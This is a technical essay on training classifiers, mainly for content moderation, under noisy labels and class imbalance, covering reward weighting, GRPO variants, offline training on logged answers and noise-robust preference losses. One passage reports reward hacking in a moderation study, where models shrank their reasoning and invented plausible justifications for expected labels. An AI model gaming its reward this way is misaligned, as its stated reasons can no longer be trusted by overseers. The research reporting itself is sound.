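In the 10,000-message example with 5% noise, 950 messages are labelled "unsafe", but 475 of them are safe. Balancing the recorded classes gives each "unsafe" label 9.5 times the weight of a "safe" one, which raises the share of the total weight on wrong labels from 5% to 25%. Among safe messages, the ratio of weight on correct labels to weight on wrong ones falls from 19:1 to 2:1.

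They still win, and this holds more generally. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) proves that the balanced loss on noisy labels equals a constant times the balanced loss on clean labels, plus an excess term. The constant is $1-\alpha-\beta$ in the notation used earlier for AUROC, or about 0.5 in this example. For mean absolute error, the excess term is fixed, so the noise does not change which model is best. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that developers can optimise balanced error this way without knowing the noise rates, whereas optimising ordinary error requires both the noise rates and the true class sizes.

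The proof assumes that noise depends only on the true class. This assumption fails in the earlier dialect example, where annotators wrongly mark 30% of harmless messages in the dialect as "unsafe" and 5% of the rest. Suppose they also miss 5% of the real threats. An unweighted model that learns this pattern gives a clearly harmless message in the dialect a 0.30 probability of being unsafe, so a filter with a cutoff of 0.5 lets it through. Balancing the recorded classes raises that probability to 0.72, and the filter blocks every such message.

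Developers should therefore deal with label noise before or while weighting the classes. The simplest way is to relabel all 950 "unsafe" messages, which removes 475 of the 500 errors. If the model has already trained on weighted noisy labels, the developer should first undo the weights using the recorded class sizes and then reverse the effect of the noise. An output of 0.9 then means a true probability of 48%, whereas the formula for clean labels would have given 32%.

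### Collapse to the common answer under rewards

A policy that always answers "safe" gets an average reward of 0.95 per message on the true labels, so learning anything else can add at most 0.05. Reward training can also push a model further towards the common answer than cross-entropy does. Consider again a model that cannot tell messages apart and gives each one the same probability $h$ of being "unsafe". Under cross-entropy, the unsafe messages push $h$ up harder as it falls, so it stops falling at 0.05. Under the reward, the unsafe messages push $h$ up with a force of $500\,h(1-h)$, and the safe messages push it down with a force of $9{,}500\,h(1-h)$. The downward force is always 19 times the upward one, so $h$ falls towards zero.

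Class weights help here too. If the reward for matching the label is 10 on unsafe messages and 0.53 on safe ones, always answering "safe" and always answering "unsafe" both give an average reward of 0.5, and a perfect policy gets 1.

More generally, let $r_{ya}$ be the reward for answer $a$ when the correct label is $y$. Blocking a message earns more than passing it if

$$\eta\,(r_{11}-r_{10})>(1-\eta)(r_{00}-r_{01}),$$

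so the rewards imply the cutoff

$$t=\frac{r_{00}-r_{01}}{(r_{00}-r_{01})+(r_{11}-r_{10})}.$$

Balanced weights imply a cutoff of 0.05, which means counting a missed threat as 19 times as bad as a blocked harmless message. It is better to start from how bad each mistake really is. This has to go into the reward before training, because a policy that maximises reward gives probabilities of 0 or 1, which leaves little room to move the cutoff later.

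*AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used rewards of this kind at Microsoft to train a model that decides whether to show adverts in a conversation. A correct answer earns 1, a missed opportunity −1 and an unwelcome advert −2. A mistake therefore lowers the reward by 3 when an advert is unsuitable and by 2 when it is suitable. This makes an unwelcome advert 1.5 times as bad as a missed opportunity, although the penalties alone suggest a ratio of 2. Showing an advert has the higher expected reward only when the probability that it is suitable is above 0.6.

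Label noise limits how unequal the rewards can be. The program compares answers with recorded labels, so the cutoff applies to the probability of an "unsafe" label. At 5% noise, even a certainly safe message has a 0.05 probability of that label. If missing an unsafe message counts 19 times as much as blocking a safe one, blocking and passing this message have the same expected reward. At any higher ratio, the best policy blocks everything. To get a cutoff of $t$ on the true probability that a message is unsafe, the developer should choose rewards that give the noise-corrected cutoff from earlier, $(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)t+\rho_0$. For $t=0.05$ this is 0.095, a ratio of about 9.5 to 1.

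GRPO removes such weights altogether. All the answers to one message face the same label, so with two possible answers a group contains only two different rewards, $H$ and $L$. If $k$ of $G$ answers earn the higher reward $H$, the standard deviation is $(H-L)\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, and dividing by it gives

$$A_H=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_L=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the gap $H-L$. If six of eight answers to an unsafe message are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 whether the class weight is 1 or 10. Zuo and colleagues therefore subtract the group's average but do not divide by the standard deviation. With a weight of 10, each correct answer then has an advantage of 2.5.

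Their change also reduces the weight on inputs the model rarely gets right. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that GRPO weights each input by $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers. Without the division, the weight becomes $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. For a rare threat that the model catches 2% of the time, the weight falls from 0.14 to 0.02, so a class weight of about 7 only offsets this drop. *DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025) also tackles imbalance by adjusting GRPO's rewards, and any such method has to make sure that the normalisation doesn't cancel the adjustment.

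### Why GRPO stalls, and a balanced variant

When one answer is rare, GRPO very often samples groups in which every response gets the same reward, and these groups provide no learning signal. If the model gives the rare answer with probability 0.02, a group of eight contains only the common answer with probability $0.98^8$, or 85%. This falls to 27% for groups of 64, but each group takes eight times as much compute to generate.

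When the rare answer appears and matches the label, GRPO reinforces it strongly. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that a single correct answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. PPO's clipping does not prevent this, because it limits the change in probability, not the advantage. A lucky guess gets the same boost as sound reasoning, and guesses are often right when there are only two possible answers. If the label is wrong, GRPO reinforces the wrong answer.

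Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, measured how common identical groups are in three tasks: deciding whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it; predicting from reviewers' comments whether a conference accepted a paper; and predicting from discharge notes whether a patient returned to hospital. They first trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, then sampled a group of eight answers for each training example. In 72% to 81% of the groups, the answers were all correct or all wrong.

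Their remedy is Balanced Dynamic GRPO (BD-GRPO). Each batch has an equal quota for every class. The algorithm draws six times as many candidate examples as it needs, samples eight answers to each, discards the examples whose answers all receive the same reward, and fills each quota from the rest. If a class has too few examples left, the algorithm fills the gap with random examples from that class. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores.

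| | Contracts | Paper reviews | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the rarest class | 11% | 37% | 22% |
| Groups with mixed rewards | 18.8% | 21.9% | 28.5% |
| Before reward training | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| BD-GRPO | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 |
| BD-GRPO without class quotas | 0.857 | 0.823 | 0.586 |
| BD-GRPO without discarding groups | 0.841 | 0.817 | 0.645 |
| Classifier trained on labels only | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.630 |

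Without class quotas, the readmission model predicted that 6% of patients would return, when the true figure was 22%. Its macro-F1 also fell below its level before reward training. The quotas made little difference on the contracts, even though the rarest class there is half as common as readmission. Readmission is the hardest of the three tasks to predict, and a model that can't find good evidence for the rare answer gets the most reward by always giving the common one. The degree of class imbalance may therefore be a poor guide to the risk of this collapse.

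Discarding identical groups mainly saves training time. The version that kept them had three times as many updates and still scored slightly lower, and BD-GRPO reached its best result three to five times faster. Zhou and colleagues found that BD-GRPO's gains over the previous stage were statistically significant for contracts and readmission but not for paper reviews. They trained each version only once, and their tests do not account for variation between training runs, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence that one version is better.

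### A content moderation study with few labels

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Meta report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* that reward training needs 10 to 100 times fewer labels than supervised fine-tuning. They say this would be valuable because labels are slow and expensive to collect. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples, then spend about two months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Getting from a few hundred labels to a few thousand takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

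Liu and colleagues tested models on three yes-or-no questions about policy violations, identified only as Task1, Task2 and Task3, using data from Meta's products. The prompt contained the policy, the content and account details, and the model reasoned step by step before answering. For the main comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, with GRPO on 661 examples for Task1 and 200 for Task3. Their main measure was recall at the threshold where 90% of flagged items were real violations.

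Reward training on a few hundred examples often matched or beat supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. Adding reward training to a model already fine-tuned on thousands of examples raised recall by 5 to 15 points. The benefit shrank as the supervised data grew because, according to Liu and colleagues, heavy fine-tuning leaves the model less able to explore other answers.

The figure of 100 comes from a further experiment on Task1. Before training, Liu and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-8B, answer each of 677 examples six times. They called an example easy if all six answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and a disagreement if the answers differed.

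| Training examples | Number | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Easy and disagreement | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Easy | 566 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Disagreement | 61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

(The groups don't quite add up, since 566 and 61 make 627.) Training on 61 examples worked as well as training on the full set. This fits the account of identical groups, because disagreements are the examples most likely to produce mixed rewards. Liu and colleagues also say that removing hard examples consistently improved performance, but the second row is slightly worse than the first.

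The hundredfold figure comes from multiplying the roughly tenfold saving from reward training by the elevenfold saving from this filter. The two savings come from different models, and the filter started from examples that already had labels. The filter could still save labelling work in practice, because a developer can find disagreements before anyone labels the data and send only those examples to the experts.

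The main comparison may also favour reward training, because the reward-training examples were high-quality and sampled in the same way as the reference data that defined the correct answers. The paper does not say this about the tens of thousands of supervised examples. If those had noisier labels or a different mix of content, part of the saving comes from better data.

The method also needs many sampled answers. The Task1 score was 0.17 with eight answers per example and 0.65 with 64. Increasing the effective batch size from 128 to 1,024 raised recall on Task1 from 0.18 to 0.81. A developer who tried the method with common default settings could easily conclude that it doesn't work.

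Liu and colleagues also report that when the reward depended only on the final label, performance soon stopped improving and the written reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. They call this reward hacking. Measured factual errors fell at the same time, but mainly because shorter explanations contain fewer claims to check. Models that went straight to reward training followed instructions less well, while those that began with supervised fine-tuning kept the required structure but more often invented plausible reasons for the expected label.

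To counter this, they rewarded four things equally: the correct label, the required format, a suitable length and reasoning that another model judged to follow the policy. F1 on Task1 was 0.61 for Qwen3-8B and 0.60 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, up from 0.49 and 0.47 with rewards for only the label and format, though the confidence intervals overlap. Qwen3-8B scored 0.87 on Task1 in the filtering experiment, so the two experiments probably used different test data or settings. Liu and colleagues also weight rewards by the inverse frequency of the labels, but their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would cancel any weight shared by all the answers to an example.

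The last failure is that the label's probability is usually close to 0 or 1, because the model has already reached an answer in its reasoning. This makes it hard to choose a threshold. Averaging the probability over several sampled chains of reasoning raised recall on Task2 by up to 5 points, with little benefit beyond four samples. Having the model give a first answer, check specific facts and then answer again raised recall at 90% precision on Task3 from 5% to 59%.

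### Written reasoning or the reward?

The reward alone is unlikely to explain a large reduction in the labels needed. For a model that answers in one word, it amounts to a supervised loss that gives less weight to hard examples. Liu and colleagues' reward-trained models also reasoned about a written policy before answering, and they do not say whether the supervised examples included reasoning. A fair test would train four models on the same few hundred labels, one with written reasoning and one without under each objective.

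The model had much of the ability before training. Qwen3-8B answered at least 80% of the Task1 examples correctly six times out of six with no training. On Task2, a supervised model's accuracy was 72% with one answer and 77% with a majority vote over 32 answers. After reward training, accuracy with one answer was 82%. Voting alone gave about half of that improvement, which suggests that reward training partly makes the model more consistent in giving answers it could already reach. A few labels may be enough for that, but probably not for teaching the model a policy it misunderstands.

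The results of Zhou and colleagues also suggest that reasoning helps only modestly when labels are plentiful. With 7,000 to 8,600 training examples per task, their label-only classifier scored within half a point of BD-GRPO on two tasks and about two points below it on the third. It beat the model trained to reason by imitation on two of the three tasks and scored within half a point of it on the other.

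With fewer labels, the better method depends on the test. Jungo and Fischer (2025), in *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,600 scanned documents from RVL-CDIP. On documents similar to the training set, supervised fine-tuning on labels alone reached 85.6% and GRPO with written reasoning reached 77.5%. On modern documents, GRPO reached 96.2% and supervised fine-tuning 94.2%. When they trained on ten document types and tested on six others, GRPO reached 78.7% and supervised fine-tuning only 43.2%, because the supervised model kept answering with the types it had learned. Part of the supervised model's lead on similar documents may come from learning to copy RVL-CDIP's many label errors.

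Jungo and Fischer also switched the reasoning off after training. On the ten familiar types, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 75.9%, but roughly a third of the answers no longer followed the required format, so the drop overstates the value of the reasoning. For a model that had supervised fine-tuning before GRPO, switching the reasoning off raised accuracy from 88.4% to 91.1%.

Reasoning can be a disadvantage when positives are rare and false alarms must be kept rare too. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a model that reasoned before judging safety caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. With a stricter threshold that allowed only 1% false alarms, it caught 13.8%, because reasoning had made the model nearly certain of many of its false alarms. If 500 of 10,000 messages were unsafe, the first setting would catch about 385 of them and block about 1,450 safe messages. The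 stricter setting would block 95 safe messages but catch only 69 unsafe ones.

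## Training on stored answers and their rewards

A log of past decisions records one answer $a$ to each message $x$ and the reward $r$ for that answer. The methods below are for logs that do not show what reward another answer would have received, either because the reward is a rating, a cost or a count of complaints, or because the answers are longer texts.

### Copying good answers

The simplest method discards the badly rewarded answers and runs supervised fine-tuning on the rest. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this relates to expected reward. Let $\mu(a\mid x)$ be the probability with which the earlier system gave the stored answer. For rewards that are never negative, the inequality $z\ge 1+\log z$ gives

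$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\,r\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{a\sim\mu}\big[r\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

When rewards are 0 or 1, the right-hand side is the objective for fine-tuning on only the good answers, so this fine-tuning raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact when the model matches the earlier system and loosens as the model moves away from it.

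Filtering also removes the examples that show where the earlier system went wrong. Suppose a moderation tool handled 10,000 messages, blocking 300 of the 500 unsafe ones and 475 of the 9,500 safe ones. Keeping only its correct decisions leaves 9,325 messages and drops its 675 mistakes. Unsafe messages, already the rare class, fall from 5% to 3.2% of the data.

A developer can instead keep every answer and multiply each answer's loss by its reward, which gives the objective $-r\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, apply this to short conversations in which the model reasons about an answer or asks a clarifying question. They report large gains in reward and language quality over methods based on supervised fine-tuning and on DPO. Qin and Springenberg propose two refinements, one that samples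 examples in proportion to a quality score and another that adds weights that change during training to tighten the bound. A model trained with the second reached 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and did better than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

The weakness of reward weighting is that its result depends on which answers the earlier system preferred. If similar messages share a prediction, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\mu(a\mid x)\,r$, the earlier system's probability of giving that answer times its reward. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0.5, and the earlier system was right about a certain kind of message only 20% of the time. The product is 0.2 for the right answer and 0.4 for the wrong one, so the model gives the right answer a probability of one third. Adding 1 to every reward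 lowers this to one quarter, although it doesn't change which answer is better.

### Weighting by advantage

Subtracting a baseline from the reward removes much of this dependence. *Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called A-LoL, which first fine-tunes a reference model on the stored answers. A small added network then learns to predict the reference model's reward on each input. The advantage of a stored answer is its actual reward minus this prediction. A-LoL drops answers with a negative advantage and trains on the others, sampling those with larger advantages more often.

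In the example above, the average reward is 0.6, so right answers have an advantage of 0.4 and wrong ones −0.1. A-LoL would therefore train only on the right answers. If the tool had never answered such messages correctly, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

Baheti and colleagues compared several methods on conversations between people and an assistant, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and three random seeds. A separate reward model scored the outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses scored 51.9, reward weighting 54.8, and A-LoL 57.3, even though it dropped about a third of those responses.

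They also trained a smaller model on Reddit replies, with a reward that added up five automatic scores for qualities such as fluency and safety. A-LoL scored 3.15 after training on replies that users had voted up and 3.14 after training on replies they had voted down. It dropped 36% of the first set and 48% of the second. The noise that Baheti and colleagues describe the method as robust to was in the quality of the replies, not in the rewards. The method used the rewards to identify poor replies, and they evaluated the final model with the same kinds of scores. If a reward is too high by mistake, the advantage is too high as well, and the method gives a bad answer more weight in training.

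### Correcting for how the log arose

Importance weights correct for how often the earlier system chose each answer. If the system blocked 10% of a certain kind of message and passed the other 90%, dividing each reward by $\mu$ counts every blocked message 10 times and every passed one about 1.1 times, as if the system had chosen both answers equally often. Multiplying by the model's probability of the answer gives the ratio $\pi_\theta/\mu$ in the formula for $J$ above, and the average of $r\,\pi_\theta/\mu$ over the log is an unbiased estimate of the model's expected reward.

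This works only if the tool sometimes gave each answer and the developer knows how often. A filter that blocks everything above a fixed threshold has a $\mu$ of 0 or 1, and no weighting can recover the reward for an answer it never gave. A-LoL also uses importance weights, but with the fine-tuned reference model's probabilities in place of $\mu$. The weights contributed about one point of A-LoL's score of 57.3.

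Long answers cause a second problem, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A 100-token answer has a weight of almost 14,000 if each token's ratio is 1.1, but about 0.00003 if each is 0.9, so a few answers can dominate an update. Limiting the ratio for an answer to at most 1 prevents this but adds some bias. Good answers to which the model gives a low probability still have almost no influence, so the model learns little from hard cases, as it does under the expected reward.

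### Pushing down bad answers

Bad answers also contain information, which a developer can use by giving good answers a reward $r$ of +1 and bad ones −1. The simplest update, $r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$, is risky on stored answers because the objective for a bad answer, $-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$, grows without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero. The objective for a good answer, $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$, cannot rise above 0.

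The push on a bad answer's score has magnitude $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the model's probability of giving that answer, so it grows as the answer becomes less likely. It rises from 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.99 at a probability of 0.01. Relabelling the example with the other answer would give a push of only 0.01 by then, because the model would already have learned the label. The penalty instead keeps changing the model's shared weights to suppress an answer the model would rarely give. When answers are long, the probability taken from a bad one can also move to malformed text. Fresh sampling avoids the growing push on unlikely answers, because an answer with a probability of 0.01 would appear on average only once in 100 samples, making the average push 0.0099.

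Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy called TOPR in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. Good answers get the full supervised update. Bad answers get an update multiplied by $\min(\pi_\theta/\mu,\,1)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability of giving the answer and $\mu$ is the earlier system's. This multiplier shrinks to zero as the model stops giving the answer. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has an upper bound, and that any fixed positive minimum weight on bad answers would remove that bound. The table shows the pull on an answer's score when the model's probability has fallen to 0.01 and the earlier system's probability was 0.5.

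| Method | Pull towards a good answer | Push away from a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good answers only | 0.99 | 0 |
| Rewards of +1 and −1, no weights | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Importance weights | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| TOPR | 0.99 | 0.02 |

A low baseline also prevents the collapse, but only by discarding information. With rewards of +1 and −1, subtracting a baseline of −1 gives 2 and 0, which is the same as dropping the bad answers.

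To test TOPR, Le Roux and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model write 16 solutions to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems, then trained it on the stored solutions in a single pass. The unweighted method improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most outputs lacked the required closing phrase. PPO stalled because most answers soon reached its limit on changes in probability. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but clearly worse than TOPR.

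Full importance weights matched TOPR under the usual cap on the size of each update. When the cap was 100 times higher and 60% of the solutions were wrong, training with full importance weights made the model worse, raising its rate of unusable reasoning from 12% to 31%. TOPR still improved the model under these conditions.

The experiment closest to classification trained the model on 480,000 examples to judge whether solutions to harder problems were correct. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, and the share of unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. If unreadable verdicts counted as errors, accuracy on the readable ones rose from about 50% to 72%, so the model learned more than how to format its verdicts. The experiment had no supervised model for comparison.

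TOPR worked best when bad answers carried most of the weight, with good ones making up an effective 10–20% of the data. This setting would be a poor choice for a moderation log. If a tool is right 95% of the time and 5% of the rewards are wrong, half of the answers marked bad are really good, for the same reason that half of the "unsafe" labels were wrong in the earlier example. The mathematics experiments checked final answers against reference solutions, so they provide little evidence about the effect of such errors. TOPR also applies the full cross-entropy gradient to a bad answer wrongly marked good, so it does not protect against that error either.

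### Correct rewards that act like noisy labels

*Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) shows that a flexible model can learn wrong answers from a log even when every reward is correct. Suppose again that right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0.5. A model that can fit each message separately raises the objective by copying any stored answer with a positive reward, including the wrong ones. The log does not show that the other answer would have earned more, so the model learns to copy every stored answer. If the tool was right 80% of the time, this is the same as training on labels that are 20% wrong.

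Importance weights do not help, because they change how much each message counts but not which answer is best for it. Reward-weighted fine-tuning has the same fault, since its loss for any answer with a positive reward is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues make the equivalence exact. Let the right answer earn 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2, and let the tool choose them 80% and 20% of the time. Dividing reward by probability gives 1 in both cases, so the objective becomes

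$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x_i),$$

which is the expected reward for matching labels flipped at random 20% of the time. That objective tolerates symmetric noise if the model learns only general patterns, as shown earlier, but not if it memorises individual messages.

Subtracting 0.75 from the rewards of 1 and 0.5 removes the fault. The rewards become 0.25 and −0.25, so the model copies right answers and avoids wrong ones, and with two possible answers it always chooses correctly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call an objective action-stable if the same prediction is best whichever answer was stored. An objective that multiplies the stored answer's probability by a number is action-stable only if that number is positive for exactly one answer.

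A single baseline is not always enough. On a heated forum, even right decisions may draw complaints and earn 0.4, while wrong ones earn 0.2. Subtracting a baseline of 0.75 makes both rewards negative, so the model learns the opposite of whatever the tool did. The baseline has to lie between the two rewards for every message, and finding one that does is generally as hard as predicting the rewards.

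Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore recommend predicting the rewards. The developer trains a model to estimate the reward for each message and answer, using squared error on the stored answers, and then chooses the answer with the higher estimate. Correct estimates minimise this loss whichever answers the log contains. If the tool gave every answer with probability at least $\tau$, the average reward lost compared with the best policy is at most

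$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{\tau}}\sqrt{\text{mean squared error of the predictions}}.$$

They instead prove a lower bound for copying. With two answers, the loss on the training messages is at least $\tau$ times the average reward gap between the answers, wherever the objective is unstable. In the 80% example, the bound is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is exactly what the model loses by copying the tool. The bound is highest when the tool chose at random, even though random choices keep importance weights moderate. Copying a tool that is usually wrong loses even more reward than copying one that chose at random.

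Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 photographs, using a log of random guesses and the reward for each. Errors were large when the rewards were shifted to 1.1 for right guesses and 0.1 for wrong ones. Shifting them to 0.9 and −0.1 instead removed much of the problem, but predicting the reward worked best. Their theory covers performance on the training messages. For new messages, they prove a lasting loss only for a model that copies the nearest stored example, and they conjecture that a similar result holds for neural networks.

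### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Chatbot users often leave only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and rarely compare two answers to the same question. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts DPO to such data. DPO uses an implicit reward, $s(a)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(a\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more probable training has made an answer. The paper's method, BCO, uses this reward as the score of a classifier that predicts whether an answer got a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trains the classifier with cross-entropy.

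Separate thumbs can replace pairs because, for a good answer with score $s_w$ and a bad one with score $s_l$,

$$-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)\ \le\ -\log\sigma(s_w)-\log\sigma(-s_l),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The left side is the DPO loss, so lowering the two classification losses also lowers a ceiling on it. The ceiling can be high. With scores of 3 and 1, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the ceiling is 1.36. Jung and colleagues shift the scores to narrow the gap. Subtracting 2 from both leaves the DPO loss unchanged and lowers the ceiling to 0.63. As with the baseline of 0.75, it helps to put zero between good answers and bad ones.

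BCO also avoids the collapse caused by unlimited penalties, because its loss on a thumbs-down answer cannot fall below zero. Jung and colleagues report that it performed about as well as DPO on paired data and worked well on ratings of answers to real users' questions. But BCO fits users' ratings, including mistaken ones, just as supervised fine-tuning fits labels. If a user gives a thumbs-down to a correct refusal, training pushes the model away from that refusal, most strongly when the model scores it highly.

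### Preference pairs with flipped labels

In paired data, an error means the annotator marked the worse answer as better. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces DPO's logistic loss with one whose values for the two possible labels always add to a constant. The same condition makes mean absolute error tolerate symmetric noise. One such loss is $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers.

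They also show that unequal error rates matter less for pairs than for single labels, because swapping the two answers swaps the label. Suppose annotators wrongly choose the answer shown first in 30% of the cases where the second is better, and make no other mistakes. If the order is random, every pair has a 15% chance of a wrong label, which is symmetric noise. Nishimori and colleagues also consider annotators who favour one model's answers regardless of quality. This case is harder because the errors fall mainly on pairs where the other model's answer is better, and their guarantee assumes that noise does not depend on the input.

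Under those assumptions, and with unlimited data covering every pair, the loss has the same minimum on noisy labels as on clean ones. Minimising it recovers the correct ranking of the answers but not how much better one is than another. Nishimori and colleagues prove that this ranking is enough for the trained model to earn more true reward than the reference model, but they do not prove how much more.

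They tested this on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using 20,000 pairs from each of two collections and flipping some of the labels at random. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

| Flips added | Anthropic HH, DPO | Anthropic HH, symmetric | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 85.8% | 60.3% | 63.3% |
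| 20% | 81.8% | 84.4% | 58.3% | 63.5% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 82.1% | 55.5% | 60.7% |

The symmetric loss was ahead of DPO before any labels were flipped, so only part of its lead at a 40% flip rate comes from resistance to the added noise. On Anthropic HH, its score fell by 3.7 points and DPO's by 4.9. On UltraFeedback, the drops were 2.6 and 4.8. These figures are averages over ten random seeds, but the seeds varied the generated answers, so they may not reflect differences between training runs. A version of DPO with a loss correction did no better than plain DPO, even though it was given the true flip rate.

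Limited data weakens the guarantee, as it did for single labels. In a simpler test with 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, training with the symmetric loss gave 91.2% accuracy at picking the larger digit without label flips and 68.8% at a 40% flip rate. With the logistic loss, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 58.3%.

Ordinary DPO can tolerate random flips too if the data are easy to separate. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse DPO and related losses after a limited number of updates, instead of assuming that training runs until the loss is minimal. They assume that the model's internal representations of the inputs form two clusters, one for each preferred answer. With well-separated clusters, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays near zero as long as the flip rate $\epsilon$ satisfies

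$$\epsilon\ \le\ \frac12-O\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. Going from 100 pairs to 10,000 makes the square root about seven times smaller, so the model can tolerate a flip rate much closer to one half. Looser clusters need far more data for the same tolerance.

Im and Li obtain nearly the same result when annotators are more likely to err on close comparisons, a more realistic assumption than uniform flips. Their setting also resembles classification, since each response is a single token. However, neither analysis covers a prejudice shared by annotators, such as one against a dialect, that reverses the labels on a recognisable group of messages.

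### Fresh answers against stored ones

The clearest evidence for fresh answers is the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues described earlier, in which mathematics scores were about five points higher when the answers were refreshed regularly than when they were generated once. Le Roux and colleagues also found that TOPR kept improving over several rounds of generating new solutions and training on them. However, they did not train for equally long on the first set alone, so some or all of the improvement may have come from the extra training.

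Baheti and colleagues found the opposite on their assistant conversations. PPO with fresh answers scored 48.0, below A-LoL at 57.3 and DPO at 58.6, although it ran for 2.6 times as many training steps. It matched A-LoL on harmlessness but was much less helpful, and its answers were less than half as long. They attribute this to PPO needing a good starting model and a well-calibrated reward model. The comparison used one PPO implementation on an early Llama model, so it is weak evidence against fresh sampling in general. It shows, however, that fresh answers can be worse than stored ones when the reward is unreliable.

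The two results differ in how the reward was produced. The mathematics problems came with reference answers, so a program could check any new solution. In the conversations, a learned model had to estimate the quality of each new reply. Logs of complaints or ratings resemble the conversation case, because they contain no feedback on answers the system has never given. To train on new answers, the developer must either collect feedback on them or rely on a model trained on the old log and accept that model's errors.

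## Experiments with wrong labels in reward training

Two research groups reported in 2025 that reward training on mathematics works almost as well with very poor labels. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained models on answers that were supposedly all wrong. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, came within 5% of that achieved by training on correct answers. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the rewards at random, and their models still improved. Zhu and Kang (2026) summarise both results in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They dispute the first and doubt that the second applies to ordinary training.

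### Wrong labels that were right

Shao and colleagues took their wrong labels from the mistakes of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of these labels and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the reference listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar format.

To clean the data, the researchers had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. A program and a second model then compared the "wrong" labels with these lists, and the researchers checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems. Some correct labels may remain, because if only 16.4% of the labels had been correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones just 1% of the time. Any that remain would make wrong labels look less harmful than they are.

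Zhu and Kang then trained the same Qwen model with GRPO. With every label wrong, its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from the AIME and AMC competitions. Rewarding the model for putting any answer in the required box, right or wrong, led to accuracy 1.2 to 5.6 points higher than training with the wrong labels. Any gain from wrong labels therefore probably came from learning to present answers in a form that the checker can read. When the model had several attempts at each problem, the share it solved was up to 6.1 points lower than before training.

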